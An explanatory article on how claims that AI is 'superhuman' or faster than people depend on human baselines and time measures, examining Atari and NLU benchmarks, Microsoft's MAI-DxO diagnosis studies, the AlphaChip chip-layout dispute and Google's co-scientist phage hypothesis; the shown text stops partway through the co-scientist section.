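# What "superhuman" means when AI is compared with people on time: human baselines and misleading speed claims

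## What it means to call an AI system superhuman, and how speed is compared

An AI system is superhuman at a task if it does the task better than people do. Researchers and companies have used the word for programs that play chess and video games, language models that answer test questions and, more recently, systems that diagnose patients. A growing share of the claims are about time, such as the claim that a system did in hours what takes people months. Every claim of this sort depends on a human baseline, which is the human performance that the AI result is compared with, including who the people were and what conditions they worked under. Changing the people or their conditions can make the same AI result look ordinary or astonishing.

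### Better than whom

The lowest human baseline is the average person, with no particular training in the task. The next is a typical expert, such as the median practising doctor. The third is the best expert alive, which is roughly what IBM's Deep Blue faced in the chess champion Garry Kasparov. The highest is all the experts combined, meaning what a profession can do when its members pool their knowledge, split the work and check each other.

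The distance between these bars depends on the task. In arithmetic, a pocket calculator clears all four. Most adults read street signs almost perfectly, so the best reader is barely better than the average one. In medicine, the top two bars are far apart because no single doctor knows every specialty, so a claim that a system beats "doctors" leaves unclear which bar it cleared.

### Atari games and the human-normalised score

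Atari video games gave AI researchers a standard way to put a number on the comparison. For years they tested reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error from a score, on some sixty of these games. Raw points do not compare across games (30 is a decent score in Breakout and close to nothing in Private Eye), so researchers rescale them:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

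"Agent" is the program's average score, "random" is the score from pressing buttons at random, and "human" is a reference player's score. On this scale, random play scores 0% and the reference player scores 100%.

The usual reference values come from Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues, who built an early agent called the Deep Q-Network. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists them. In Breakout, random play earns 1.7 points and the human earns 30.5. An agent that averages 59.3 points beats random play by 57.6 points, while the human beats it by 28.8, so the agent gets 200%. In Pong, random play scores −20.7 and the human scores 14.6. Nobody can win by more than 21 points, so a flawless agent gets only 118%. The percentage depends partly on how far the game's maximum score is above the human's.

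Descriptions of that player differ. *Improving Weak World Models* calls the scores those of a professional, while Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, call the same baseline a beginner's. Both could be right, since someone can play games for a living and still be new to a particular one. Either way, the player was far below the best. Toromanoff and colleagues applied the formula to the world records, which exist for 58 of their 61 games, and got a median of about 4,400% and a mean of 99,300%. Rainbow, then a leading agent, looked superhuman against the reference player, with a median of 200% and a mean of 800%. When the record holder replaced the reference player in the formula, Rainbow's median was 4.2%, and it beat the record in two games.

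Time limits were already distorting the comparison. Evaluators commonly stopped a game after 30 minutes, and in some studies after five. In easy games a good agent never dies and its score grows with the time allowed, so it scores about six times as many points in 30 minutes as in five. People had set their records over several hours of play, which made the new comparison with those records unfair to the agents. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore let games run for up to 100 hours, ending one early only after five minutes without any reward. Under their stricter test rules, this raised the number of records Rainbow beat from one to three, so the time limit explained only a small part of the gap between Rainbow and the human records.

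*GDI* (2021) proposed setting the 100% mark at the world record and calling an algorithm superhuman once its mean score passes that mark. The world record is a far better baseline than an anonymous player, but a mean can hide failures in individual games. Even with each game capped at 200%, as *GDI* recommends, an agent could reach a mean of 100% by scoring 200% in half the games and 0% in the rest.

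### What published human baselines leave out

Human baselines for language tests were, if anything, weaker. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines how researchers obtained the human scores on two well-known natural language understanding (NLU) benchmarks, SuperGLUE and SQuAD. The best programs beat the human baseline on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks. But most of the humans were crowdworkers, people who do small paid jobs online, and on one task they earned $3.60 an hour. For the first version of SQuAD, researchers advised workers to answer five questions in two minutes, or 24 seconds each. For the second version, they asked for a minute per question.

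Programs answered every question in the test, while people answered only a sample, in the worst case 3% of the questions. Some of the human scores average several individuals, while others take the majority vote of five, so a "human" score can describe either an individual or a group. Declerck and colleagues also found official answers that were wrong or ambiguous. Such errors lower people's scores more than programs' scores, because a program can learn a dataset's quirks from its training examples and a person cannot.

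Declerck and colleagues concluded that nobody had real evidence for or against superhuman language ability. They criticized how human performance was measured, a problem that today's much stronger models don't fix. They wanted researchers to train and pay participants properly, report who they were, and publish each person's answers so that readers could compare a system with the best participant as well as the average one.

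*Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025), a paper on rigor and transparency in human baselines, presented a larger review two years later. Its recommendations for designing, running and reporting a baseline draw on measurement theory and earlier work on AI evaluation. Wei, Paskov and colleagues condensed them into a checklist and applied it to 115 human baselines from evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. They found that the methods were broadly not rigorous enough to measure differences between people and models robustly, and that the documentation was not detailed enough for anyone else to assess the baselines.

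An audit in *HumanVQA* (2026) covered 101 benchmark reports for models that answer questions about images. Of these, 49 include a human baseline, and only one of those states a time constraint for the people who took the test. This omission matters especially for speed comparisons, because readers of the other 48 cannot tell whether participants had ten seconds or several hours per picture.

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of AI models in chemistry and biology, developers who compare a model with people should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and any differences between their test and the model's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible.

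### Doctors with and without their books

The resources people are allowed to use, one of the items on that list, can change a result substantially. Microsoft's diagnosis system, MAI-DxO, is a good example because its developers eventually tested doctors both with and without those resources.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The doctor or program starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model with access to the full case file reveals findings only on request. A second model grades the final diagnosis from one to five. A score of four or five counts as correct, on the reasoning that treatment would be largely the same as for the true diagnosis.

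MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another picks tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth watches costs, and a fifth checks the work. Running on OpenAI's o3 model, the system diagnosed 80% of cases correctly in a cheaper configuration. It reached 85.5% when several panels worked in parallel and another panel chose among their answers.

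The human baseline was 21 physicians in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Between them they made 764 diagnoses on the 56 most recent cases and got 19.9% right. The best of them managed 41%. (The program's headline scores cover all 304 cases, but AI systems tended to do better on those 56, so this mismatch did not flatter it.)

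Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* reported a success rate "more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians", which accurately describes the experiment. The same announcement, as quoted by Fortune (2025), also claimed that across many aspects of clinical reasoning, the system's abilities "exceed those of any individual physician". This second claim compares the system with the best doctor rather than the typical one. The experiment did not test this, because it included no specialists, such as the oncologists who would be the natural experts on an obscure cancer.

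Nori and colleagues were more careful in the paper itself. They wrote that nobody should expect a single doctor to master the full range of these cases. They also asked, but did not settle, whether the right comparison is one physician or a whole hospital team. The question is fair because the program simulates a panel, or several panels in its best configuration, while each human worked alone.

The physicians also worked without search engines, language models or other online sources of medical information. The researchers had a decent reason for the ban, since the journal's cases are online and a quick search could have turned up the answers. But it meant that the baseline came from doctors working in a way they normally don't. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected to the loss of textbooks and colleagues, and to drawing broad conclusions from 21 generalists.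 The objection about sample size is weaker, because the best of the 21 scored 41% and the program around 80%, and a larger group of similar doctors under the same rules would be very unlikely to close that gap. The lack of reference sources could plausibly have mattered a great deal, but nobody could tell how much from the 2025 data.

Microsoft's later study appeared in *Science* in October 2026. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes the comparison group as general physicians with textbooks and the internet. The study's scores below come from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*.

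| | 2025 preprint | October 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians on the very hard cases, no references | 19.9% | 22% |
| Physicians on the very hard cases, with references | not tested | 36% |
| MAI-DxO on the very hard cases | 80% to 85.5% | 83% |
| More typical emergency cases | not tested | MAI-DxO 80%, physicians 47% |
| Specialist teams | not tested | not tested |

The physicians' scores without references, 19.9% and 22%, are close, so whatever else Microsoft changed in the hard-case test probably made little difference to them. With references, physicians scored 36%, 14 points higher. The program's advantage over the new study's physicians shrinks from about 3.8 times to 2.3 times when they can look things up. However, internet access brings back the risk, removed by the earlier ban, that physicians would come across a published case. If any did, 36% overstates their ability.

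The other big change was the second set of cases. The preprint had used only puzzles that a journal chose for their difficulty, with no healthy patients or benign complaints, which Nori and colleagues had listed as a limitation. On the second set, which has more typical emergency cases, the advantage drops to 1.7 times. The program scored 80% or a little above throughout, so the advantage fell from "four times" to "less than twice" almost entirely because the human scores were higher.

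The margin of 83% to 36% is still large, and the earlier objection about missing references no longer accounts for it, because these generalists had their books. The result is strong evidence about typical generalists working alone on simulated cases, but neither experiment tested the program against leading specialists or a hospital team.

### The speed ratio

Claims about time need all of this, plus a measurement of how long the person and the system each take. The basic measure is the speed ratio, which is human time divided by AI time for the same task at the same quality. If a person needs ten hours and a system needs two, the ratio is five. Nearly all the difficulty lies in getting two times that are comparable.

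The human and AI times being compared have to cover the same task. A scientist who spends a year on a problem may spend much of it working out which question to ask, and a system that receives the finished question in a prompt skips that work.

Both outputs must also meet the same quality threshold, the standard that work has to reach before its time counts. In the MAI-DxO preprint, physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes per case, but they got four out of five diagnoses wrong. Dividing that average by the program's running time would therefore give a misleading speed ratio. The average measures how long the physicians worked before they stopped, and nobody knows how long they would have needed to be right 80% of the time, or whether they could have been. They had no time limit, but the researchers had asked them to complete as many cases as possible, which gave them a reason to work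 quickly.

Time-to-solution is the time from a stated starting point to a result that meets the threshold, and the choice of starting point can outweigh every other factor. Someone may start timing the AI when the program begins to run, leaving out weeks that engineers spent preparing the data. The endpoint matters too, because a program's first output often still needs review time, the time people spend checking the output and repairing or redoing it. A person's finished work usually already includes some checking.

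A speed ratio means little without the resources used on each side: how many people, how many machines, which tools and reference works, and how much money. Doubling the hardware may halve the AI system's time without making it more capable.

Finally, the human time has to be measured, and often it hasn't been because no person ever did the job. The numerator of the ratio is then an estimate of how long people would have needed. An experienced practitioner's estimate can be informative, but it is still a guess, and any error in it carries over into the ratio. If the estimate is six months and the true figure is three, the system looks twice as fast as it really is.

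### Three ratios from one job

Even careful measurements can give very different answers, because time can be measured in several ways. For people, calendar time runs from the start of a project to its end, including nights, weekends and other duties. Labour time is the total hours everyone involved worked on the task. For AI systems, wall-clock time is the time that elapses while the system runs, however many machines or copies run at once. Agent-hours are wall-clock hours multiplied by the number of agents running in parallel.

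Suppose a museum wants a catalogue of its old photographs. Two archivists fit the job around their other work and finish in 20 days, each spending 30 hours on it. Ten AI agents working in parallel produce a catalogue of the same standard in three hours. The archivists took 480 hours of calendar time and 60 hours of labour, while the agents took three hours of wall-clock time and 30 agent-hours.

| Human clock | AI clock | Calculation | Speed ratio |
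|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | Wall-clock time | 480 / 3 | 160 |
| Labour time | Wall-clock time | 60 / 3 | 20 |
| Labour time | Agent-hours | 60 / 30 | 2 |

All three figures are correct. The 160 is useful to a museum director who only wants to know how soon the catalogue will arrive. It is a poor measure of how fast archivists work, because each of them spent only 30 of the 480 hours on the catalogue. The 20 is also misleading, because it adds up the hours of every archivist but counts the ten agents' hours only once. Comparing one worker with one agent gives 2, but this still leaves out cost, since an agent-hour might cost much less or much more than an archivist's hour.

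Now suppose the agents' catalogue falls short of the standard, and an archivist spends 12 hours checking and correcting it. The AI route then takes 15 hours of work in total, and the ratio falls from 20 to 4. The museum still saves 48 of the 60 hours of staff time.

A headline that compares hours with months makes it easy to compare a machine's running time with the length of a human project, as in the table's top row. Google's claim that its chip-design system AlphaChip produces layouts in six hours, while engineers take months, has this form. Enough detail is public to work through the case.

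## Google's chip layouts: six hours against months

A computer chip consists of dozens of blocks, such as a memory subsystem or a unit for arithmetic. One block can hold a few hundred macros, which are large components such as memory arrays, and millions of standard cells, which are small logic gates. A file called the netlist lists which components must be wired together, but not where each one goes on the chip. Macro placement means choosing where the macros go.

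Poorly placed components can require long wires, which slow signals down and use more power. They can also force too many wires through the same area, where there isn't room for them all. Standard cells are easier to place than macros because they are small enough for software to treat as points, while macros take up significant space and must not overlap. Google's engineers worked out the macro positions over many rounds, using commercial electronic design automation (EDA) programs to place the standard cells and test each layout.

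### How the program places macros

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, June 2021) described a program that learns to lay out blocks of a chip by trial and error. Google named it AlphaChip in 2024. The program divides a block into a grid, about 30 rows by 30 columns on average, and places one macro at a time, starting with the largest. At each step, a neural network takes in the netlist and the positions so far and assigns a probability to every grid cell where the next macro would fit. The program then picks a cell at random according to those probabilities. After the last macro is placed, an older method adds the standard cells, grouped into a few thousand clusters. It treats connections as springs that pull clusters together, and it pushes overlapping clusters apart.

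Only then does the network get a score:

score = −wirelength − λ × congestion − γ × density

The wirelength estimate adds up the width and height of the smallest rectangle around each set of connected components. Congestion measures how full the wiring space would be in the most crowded tenth of the grid, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. The weights λ and γ were both 0.01 in the 2021 paper. Over many thousands of attempts, the network becomes more likely to produce placements that score well.

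Reversing the signs in this formula gives the proxy cost, which the program is meant to minimize. It is a proxy for what chip makers care about, mainly speed, power and area. A commercial EDA tool can measure those, but it may need up to 72 hours per layout, and the network needs tens of thousands of scored attempts. The proxy cost takes a fraction of that time to compute, but it has no term for timing, so a layout with a low proxy cost can still produce a slow chip.

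Training has two stages. In pre-training, the network trains on up to 20 blocks from Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), the company's own AI chips. In fine-tuning, it trains for up to six hours on the new block that needs a layout, while the program keeps improving the layout.

### The claim and the results behind it

Mirhoseini and colleagues wrote that in under six hours their method produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics", while people needed months of intense effort. As evidence, they compared the network's layouts for five TPU blocks it had not been trained on with the layouts Google's engineers had designed for the previous generation of the chip.

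"Superior or comparable" is a fair description of what Mirhoseini and colleagues found. On all five blocks, the program's layout had less delay on the most delayed signal path. It used less wire on three blocks and less power on three. The engineers' layouts had a smaller total of timing violations on three blocks and less horizontal congestion on four. Every layout met the researchers' standard for a usable one, with the worst delay not much above 150 picoseconds and congestion at or below 1%. Many speed comparisons can't show that both sides passed the same quality threshold.

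Others soon dropped the second half of the phrase. The Stack, a technology news site, reported "superior designs generated in just six hours". In September 2024 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and the senior author of the 2021 paper, went further and called the layouts "superhuman" in a post that Communications of the ACM quoted in *Updates Spark Uproar*.

### What the six hours leave out

The six hours begin when an already pre-trained network receives a new block. Pre-training took another 48 hours. Since one pre-trained network can serve many blocks, the fairest way to count that time is to spread it over the number of blocks, n, that the network goes on to place:

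hours per block = (48 + 6n) / n

The six-hour figure covers only fine-tuning, and pre-training took ten times as much computation. Fine-tuning ran on 16 workers, each with one Nvidia Volta graphics processor (GPU) and ten ordinary processors (CPUs). Mirhoseini and colleagues counted a GPU as roughly ten CPUs, so a six-hour run used about 1,920 CPU-hours. Pre-training used 20 such workers for 48 hours, or about 19,200 CPU-hours by the same conversion.

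| Blocks placed | Hours per block | CPU-hours per block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 21,120 |
| 5 | 15.6 | 5,760 |
| 20 | 8.4 | 2,880 |

The last column matters because the paper also compared the program with simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that starts with some layout and keeps making random changes. It accepts changes for the worse now and then, less and less often as the run goes on, so that it does not get stuck early. Mirhoseini and colleagues gave it 2,880 CPU-hours per block and pointed out that their own method had used only 1,920. With pre-training included, their method needs 20 blocks before it gets down to 2,880. (They also found that annealing's layouts had 14.4% more wire, by the proxy's estimate, and 24.1% more congestion.)

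Pre-training time can arguably be left out when the comparison is with people, since nobody adds an engineer's years at university to the time for one layout. It should be counted when the comparison is with other software, because the older programs need no training. Igor Markov, a specialist in chip layout and the paper's most persistent critic, made this objection in *The False Dawn* (2023), calling it misleading to exclude pre-training time. He added that the six hours cover only the macros, while the times reported for commercial tools include placing every component. He also found conference talks in which the Google team showed the same chip image, with the same total wirelength, but gave running times of 12 to 24 hours.

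Google's runs for production chips also took longer than six hours, averaging eight, including a round of simulated annealing that engineers added to fine-tune the result. They later replaced that step with one that takes minutes.

If the humans really needed months, the AI was still faster even at 54 hours, which is a little over two days. The human time is the larger uncertainty.

### What the months contain

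Mirhoseini and colleagues said little about the people in the comparison. The engineers belonged to Google's TPU design team and had worked over several months, with feedback from a commercial tool. The paper does not give their number, their experience or the hours they spent on any block. It is also inconsistent about the total time, which is months in the main text but "several weeks" in the caption to a picture of one block. VentureBeat's *Google claims its AI can design computer chips in under 6 hours*, which covered an earlier version of the paper, also reported weeks. At ISPD, a yearly symposium on chip layout, a slide by a speaker named Groeneveld gave the manual time as "6 weeks ?!?".

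Google compared its new program with human designers who were already using other software. In a later list of questions and answers, which Markov quotes, Google described its strongest baseline as the design team "working directly with the assistance of commercial autoplacers", which are programs that place macros automatically. Nobody outside Google knows how much of the work those programs did.

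Markov asked whether the human figure included design changes and idle time, and the 2021 paper gives no breakdown. It does describe the engineers' routine. They make a layout, wait up to 72 hours for the EDA tool to evaluate it, and then accept it, change it or ask the chip's logic designers to alter the underlying design to make placement easier. Ten rounds at the full 72 hours would mean 30 days of waiting, during which an engineer can work on other blocks. When the logic designers change the block, the engineers also have a new placement problem to solve, whereas the program worked from one finished netlist that did not change.

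The speed ratio depends heavily on which hours are counted, as a rough calculation shows. If the human time is six weeks of calendar time, that is 1,008 hours, and dividing by six hours gives a ratio of 168. If one engineer worked on the block for 40 hours a week, the labour time is 240 hours and the ratio is 40. If the engineer spent half of that time on other blocks, the ratio is 20. Counting all the pre-training time towards a single block reduces that 20 to about 2. These working patterns are made up, but the published information rules none of them out.

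*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) compared layouts from Google's code with layouts by experts from IBM Research, ETH Zurich and the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), where the study was done. An update accepted for publication in December 2025 puts the experts' time at under 12 hours per design. Those experts worked on fixed designs, without the repeated changes of a commercial project, so the figure does not show that Google's engineers could have finished in a day. It does suggest that placing the macros takes up only a small part of the months spent on a layout. If 12 hours were the right figure for a TPU block, the program would be twice as fast as the experts when only its six hours are counted, but slower than them when the pre-training time is divided among five blocks and each block's share is added.

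### Other software was faster

The 2021 paper compared AlphaChip with human designers and with RePlAce, a much faster program from UCSD that needed less than an hour on a single CPU. By Mirhoseini and colleagues' standard, RePlAce's layouts were unusable on three of the five blocks, so they had a good reason to set its speed aside. Markov objected that they had run it on bundled cells, although its designers built it to place millions of separate cells. Mirhoseini and colleagues had reported that bundling improved RePlAce's results.

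They published no comparison with a commercial autoplacer. This was the biggest gap in the paper, because a chip company that wants faster layouts would look at commercial software before it looked at reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues filled the gap with a tool from Cadence, one of the main vendors of EDA software. Google had released part of its own code in January 2022, and they ran that code without pre-training. Markov collected the running times, in hours:

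| Chip design | Google's code, no pre-training | Simulated annealing | Cadence's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | 32.31 | 12.5 | 0.05 |
| BlackParrot | 50.51 | 12.5 | 0.33 |
| MemPool | 81.23 | 12.5 | 1.27 |

The commercial tool took between 3 and 75 minutes, and these times include all the components. It was about 64 times as fast as Google's code on MemPool and almost 650 times as fast on Ariane. Simulated annealing was given a fixed 12.5 hours, with 320 copies running in parallel, so that figure doesn't measure how soon it could have matched Google's result.

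The faster programs mostly gave better layouts too. In the older of the two chip technologies that Cheng and colleagues used, Google's code needed 36.8 metres of wire for BlackParrot, compared with 25.9 for the human expert and 23.1 for Cadence's tool. On MemPool the figures were 123.3, 107.6 and 102.9. Google's code did better on Ariane, the smallest design, where its layout had better timing than the expert's and used only about 5% more wire. Simulated annealing used less wire than Google's code in five of six tests, but Google's code had smaller total timing violations in four of the six.

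These tests also revealed a weakness in the proxy cost. On both larger designs, Google's code achieved a better proxy cost than the human expert but worse results on wire and timing. Cheng and colleagues checked whether a better proxy cost went with a better chip in 15 good layouts of Ariane. They used a rank correlation, where 1 means the two orderings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated, and got 0.26 for wire, 0.20 for the worst delay and 0.05 for power. Lowering the proxy cost quickly may therefore do little to improve the finished chip.

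### The authors' reply

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, answered that Cheng and colleagues had not tested AlphaChip at all. Their main complaint was that the test left out pre-training, which they compared to judging the Go program AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game of Go. On Ariane, they wrote, a network without pre-training took 48 hours to approach the results a pre-trained one could reach in six. If that held for other designs, the 32 to 81 hours in the table would greatly overstate AlphaChip's running time.

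Cheng and colleagues said they omitted pre-training because they could not repeat Google's, since Google had released neither the 20 TPU blocks nor the code for it (Communications of the ACM, 2023). Goldie and colleagues replied that pre-training just means running the program on several examples, which the public code had always allowed. Both can be right, because outsiders could have pre-trained a network on other designs but could not have reproduced the one Google used.

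Goldie and colleagues also noted that the San Diego team had used 8 GPUs instead of 16, and 26 of the processes that gather practice attempts instead of 512. They wrote that in four of the six tests, the team had stopped training before the network had finished learning. The designs also used 45- and 12-nanometre chip technology, while Google's blocks were below 7 nanometres, where congestion arises in different ways. These are reasonable objections to a verdict on quality, but they are a weaker defence of the speed claim, because longer training adds to the running time and the commercial tool reached its results in minutes without the extra hardware.

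Goldie and colleagues pointed out that the correlations for the proxy cost were weak but mostly positive. They also pointed out that Cheng and colleagues had looked only at layouts with a proxy cost below 0.9, which excluded most of their own results. They added that language models also learn from a noisy signal, the next word in a text, and still become useful.

They also disclosed that Google had made the missing comparison with commercial software in May 2020. For each of 20 TPU blocks, the engineer responsible ranked the competing layouts without knowing where they came from, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial autoplacer on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. Against another it won 15, lost 1 and tied 4. It produced the best layout most often, followed by human experts. This is the best evidence for AlphaChip against commercial tools, since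 Google used the full method on the chips it was built for. But Google has not released the layouts or the tools' settings, and says that the vendors' licences forbid public comparisons. The published scores measure layout quality and include no running times.

Google has also put AlphaChip's layouts into products. Goldie and colleagues count 10 blocks in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the Trillium TPU, plus 7 in Axion, a data-centre processor. Markov suggested that Google might be using its own inferior method on blocks where it did little harm. Goldie and colleagues called this absurd, given how much money depends on the chips, and wrote that the TPU team had needed a long time to trust the layouts. Their argument is persuasive about quality, because a company is unlikely to keep extending its use of bad layouts through three generations of its most important chip. But the number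 of blocks doesn't show how long it would have taken to lay them out without AlphaChip, or with Cadence's tool.

### The journal's review, and who had a stake

In September 2023 *Nature* attached a note to the paper warning readers that its performance claims were in question. A year later it removed the note and published an addendum by the authors. According to Goldie and colleagues, an editor had told them that "there is little that actually needs correcting". Markov objected in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) that the addendum mostly repeated an earlier statement and added results on just one more private block. *Nature*'s decision counts against his charge that the paper's integrity was compromised, but the human working time is no better documented than before.

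Almost everyone in this dispute has a stake in it. Google sells computing on these chips, and Mirhoseini and colleagues declared one granted patent and one application related to the method. Cheng and Kahng helped create RePlAce, the program that the 2021 paper claimed to beat. Kahng also reviewed the paper for *Nature* and wrote an admiring accompanying commentary, which he later retracted. Markov disclosed in 2023 that he had once worked at Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, and that Kahng had supervised his doctorate. Goldie and colleagues accuse Markov of not disclosing in the 2024 article that he had a senior job at Synopsys and had co-written one of the two studies the article relied on.

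A second team at Google found that an improved version of simulated annealing beat the new method. Google declined to publish the study. Goldie and colleagues say that an independent committee at the company found that the study's experiments did not support its conclusions. Google dismissed one of the study's researchers, Satrajit Chatterjee, who then sued, alleging that the *Nature* results were untrue. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct and cite a court declaration in which a Google investigator said that Chatterjee had admitted to suspecting fraud without having evidence of it.

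Because so many interests are involved, results that other people can rerun deserve the most weight. Cheng and colleagues have published their code and scripts, and report that other researchers independently repeated their simulated annealing results. Goldie and colleagues complained in 2024 that Cheng's team had not shared the processed netlists needed to check its earlier results.

### The rerun with Google's own trained network

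In August 2024 Google released a network that it had pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. This made a fairer test possible, and Cheng and colleagues carried it out for their update, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. They changed most of the conditions that Goldie and colleagues had criticised:

| | Google's 2021 set-up | 2023 test | Updated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 TPU blocks | none | Google's released network |
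| GPUs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Processes gathering attempts | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Training rounds | until progress stopped | 200 | up to 400 |
| Chip technology | below 7 nm | 45 and 12 nm | includes 7 nm designs |

They kept to 8 GPUs because a later paper from Google's own researchers had recommended that set-up.

Goldie and colleagues were right that pre-training, which the 2023 test left out, was important. On a 7-nanometre version of BlackParrot, the pre-trained network used 22% less wire than one that started from nothing. On a very large design with 532 macros, the network without pre-training failed to learn, while the pre-trained one succeeded. Goldie and colleagues also seem to have been right on a smaller point. The 2023 test had found that Google's code relied on component positions supplied by a commercial tool, but the updated test found no benefit from them.

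However, the ranking stayed the same. On that version of BlackParrot, the pre-trained network's layout still used 36% more wire than the human expert's and 22% more than simulated annealing's. The network ran for 58 hours on 8 GPUs and 576 CPU threads. Simulated annealing took under 10 hours on 80 threads, and Cadence's tool, whose layout used the least wire, took 39 minutes on 8 threads. On the design with 532 macros, AlphaChip took 189 hours, while simulated annealing took about 10 and again produced a better result. Pre-training also did not save time as promised. On Ariane, in three chip technologies, the pre-trained network took about as long to reach a good layout as one that started from scratch.

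The 58 hours is the length of a training run and may be well above the time AlphaChip needs to reach a usable layout. Cheng and colleagues often let training run for 400 rounds to avoid the charge of stopping early. Using 16 GPUs, as Google did, would also shorten the run. But if doubling the GPUs halved the time, AlphaChip would still need 29 hours on BlackParrot, against less than one for the commercial tool. Goldie and colleagues also objected that Cadence has improved its software since 2021, but the update includes two versions from before the *Nature* paper. On 7-nanometre Ariane, both used about 12% less wire than Google's code did without pre-training, with mixed results on timing.

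Cheng and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody outside the original team had published a successful reproduction of the 2021 results by November 2025. Google's TPU blocks are still private, and AlphaChip may well do better on them than on public designs, since it was pre-trained on blocks of the same kind. So the claim that it matched Google's engineers on Google's chips has not been refuted, and the blind study and the products support it. The six hours are actual machine time for the last stage of that work, but the months are a project's calendar time and include an unknown amount of waiting and redesign. On every public design where researchers have timed both, ordinary commercial software finished sooner than AlphaChip.

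## Google's co-scientist: two days against ten years

In early 2025, the speed of another Google system was compared with an even longer stretch of calendar time, a decade. Google had invited José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, to try its AI co-scientist, a program that proposes scientific hypotheses. His team asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Within two days it returned five possible explanations. The one it ranked first matched what the team had found in its own experiments but had not yet published.

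The researchers already knew the answer when they put their question to Google's co-scientist. Levey explained in *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that they chose a question whose answer they could check immediately because checking a new hypothesis might take years. The result surprised Penadés so much that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

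### The missing tails

The question was about phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head packed with DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. The tail determines which bacteria the phage can infect, often just one species.

Phages have parasites of their own, short stretches of DNA that use a phage's machinery to spread. One family of these parasites is called capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands, or cf-PICIs. They can build their own heads but not tails, so they cannot enter a new bacterium unaided. Yet they occur in more than 200 bacterial species, and they can carry genes that make bacteria more dangerous or resistant to antibiotics.

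According to O'Hare in *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*, the solution is that cf-PICIs take tails from other phages. Some can use tails from several phage species, and each new kind of tail gives them access to different bacteria.

### What the system did in two days

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the program works. A scientist types in a research goal, and several agents built on Google's Gemini 2.0 language model divide the work. One searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, another reviews them for errors and novelty, and a third pairs them and simulates a scientific debate about which is better. Hypotheses gain or lose rating points after each debate, as chess players do after a game. Other agents rewrite and combine the leading hypotheses, which then enter further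 debates.

None of this involves a laboratory. The ratings come from the system's own debates, so a hypothesis can be rated highly and still be wrong. Gottweis and colleagues also asked the system for drugs that nobody had tried against a form of leukaemia, and experts chose three of its suggestions for testing. At low doses, KIRA6 stopped several cancer cell lines from growing, while the other two drugs had little effect.

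In Penadés's case, the system produced a hypothesis in two days, and his team's earlier experiments showed that it was correct. The time-to-solution was two days if the quality threshold is a plausible idea worth testing, but the system never reached the higher threshold of an established mechanism. A team without Penadés's results would have had a ranked list of five ideas and much laboratory work still to do.

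### What the ten years contain

Levey wrote that the team had been pondering the topic for over ten years, but the topic is much broader than the question of how cf-PICIs move between species. According to O'Hare, the team discovered cf-PICIs in 2023, so nobody can have spent a decade on that question.

The longer period makes sense as the age of a research programme. *Phage-inducible chromosomal islands are ubiquitous within the bacterial universe* (Fillol-Salom, Martínez-Rubio and colleagues, 2018), which Penadés co-wrote, reported that a wider family of these elements was common in a large group of bacteria where few people had looked. The team then found the cf-PICIs, learned that they make their own heads, noticed how many species they inhabit, and proposed and tested an explanation. The system started with the question this work had produced.

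The speed ratio depends on which part of that history goes on the human side:

| Human period | Calendar time | Ratio to two days |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the wider topic | 10 years | about 1,800 |
| From the 2023 discovery to the test of the system in 2024 | at most 2 years, by publication date | at most about 365 |
| Thinking of the hypothesis | unknown | unknown |

Only the last row compares the same work, and Imperial's accounts don't give a figure for it. The second row is a little too strict, because the team must have known about cf-PICIs for some time before publishing, but it still includes the experiments. All the human figures are calendar time, during which the laboratory also worked on other things.

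Penadés's team said that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved them years, though they would still have needed to do the experiments, according to Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*. This is believable, since a laboratory can lose a lot of time to a wrong idea. But a co-scientist at the start of the ten years would have lacked some of the most useful papers, because Penadés's team had not yet written them.

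### What the system had to go on

Criticism centered on one of those papers, the team's 2023 work on how this family of elements "steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". New Scientist reported that the paper "was fed to the system", in a passage that a reader quoted under Slashdot's *Google's AI 'Co-Scientist' Solved a 10-Year Superbug Problem in Two Days*. So the system's input already included the central idea, that the elements steal tails.

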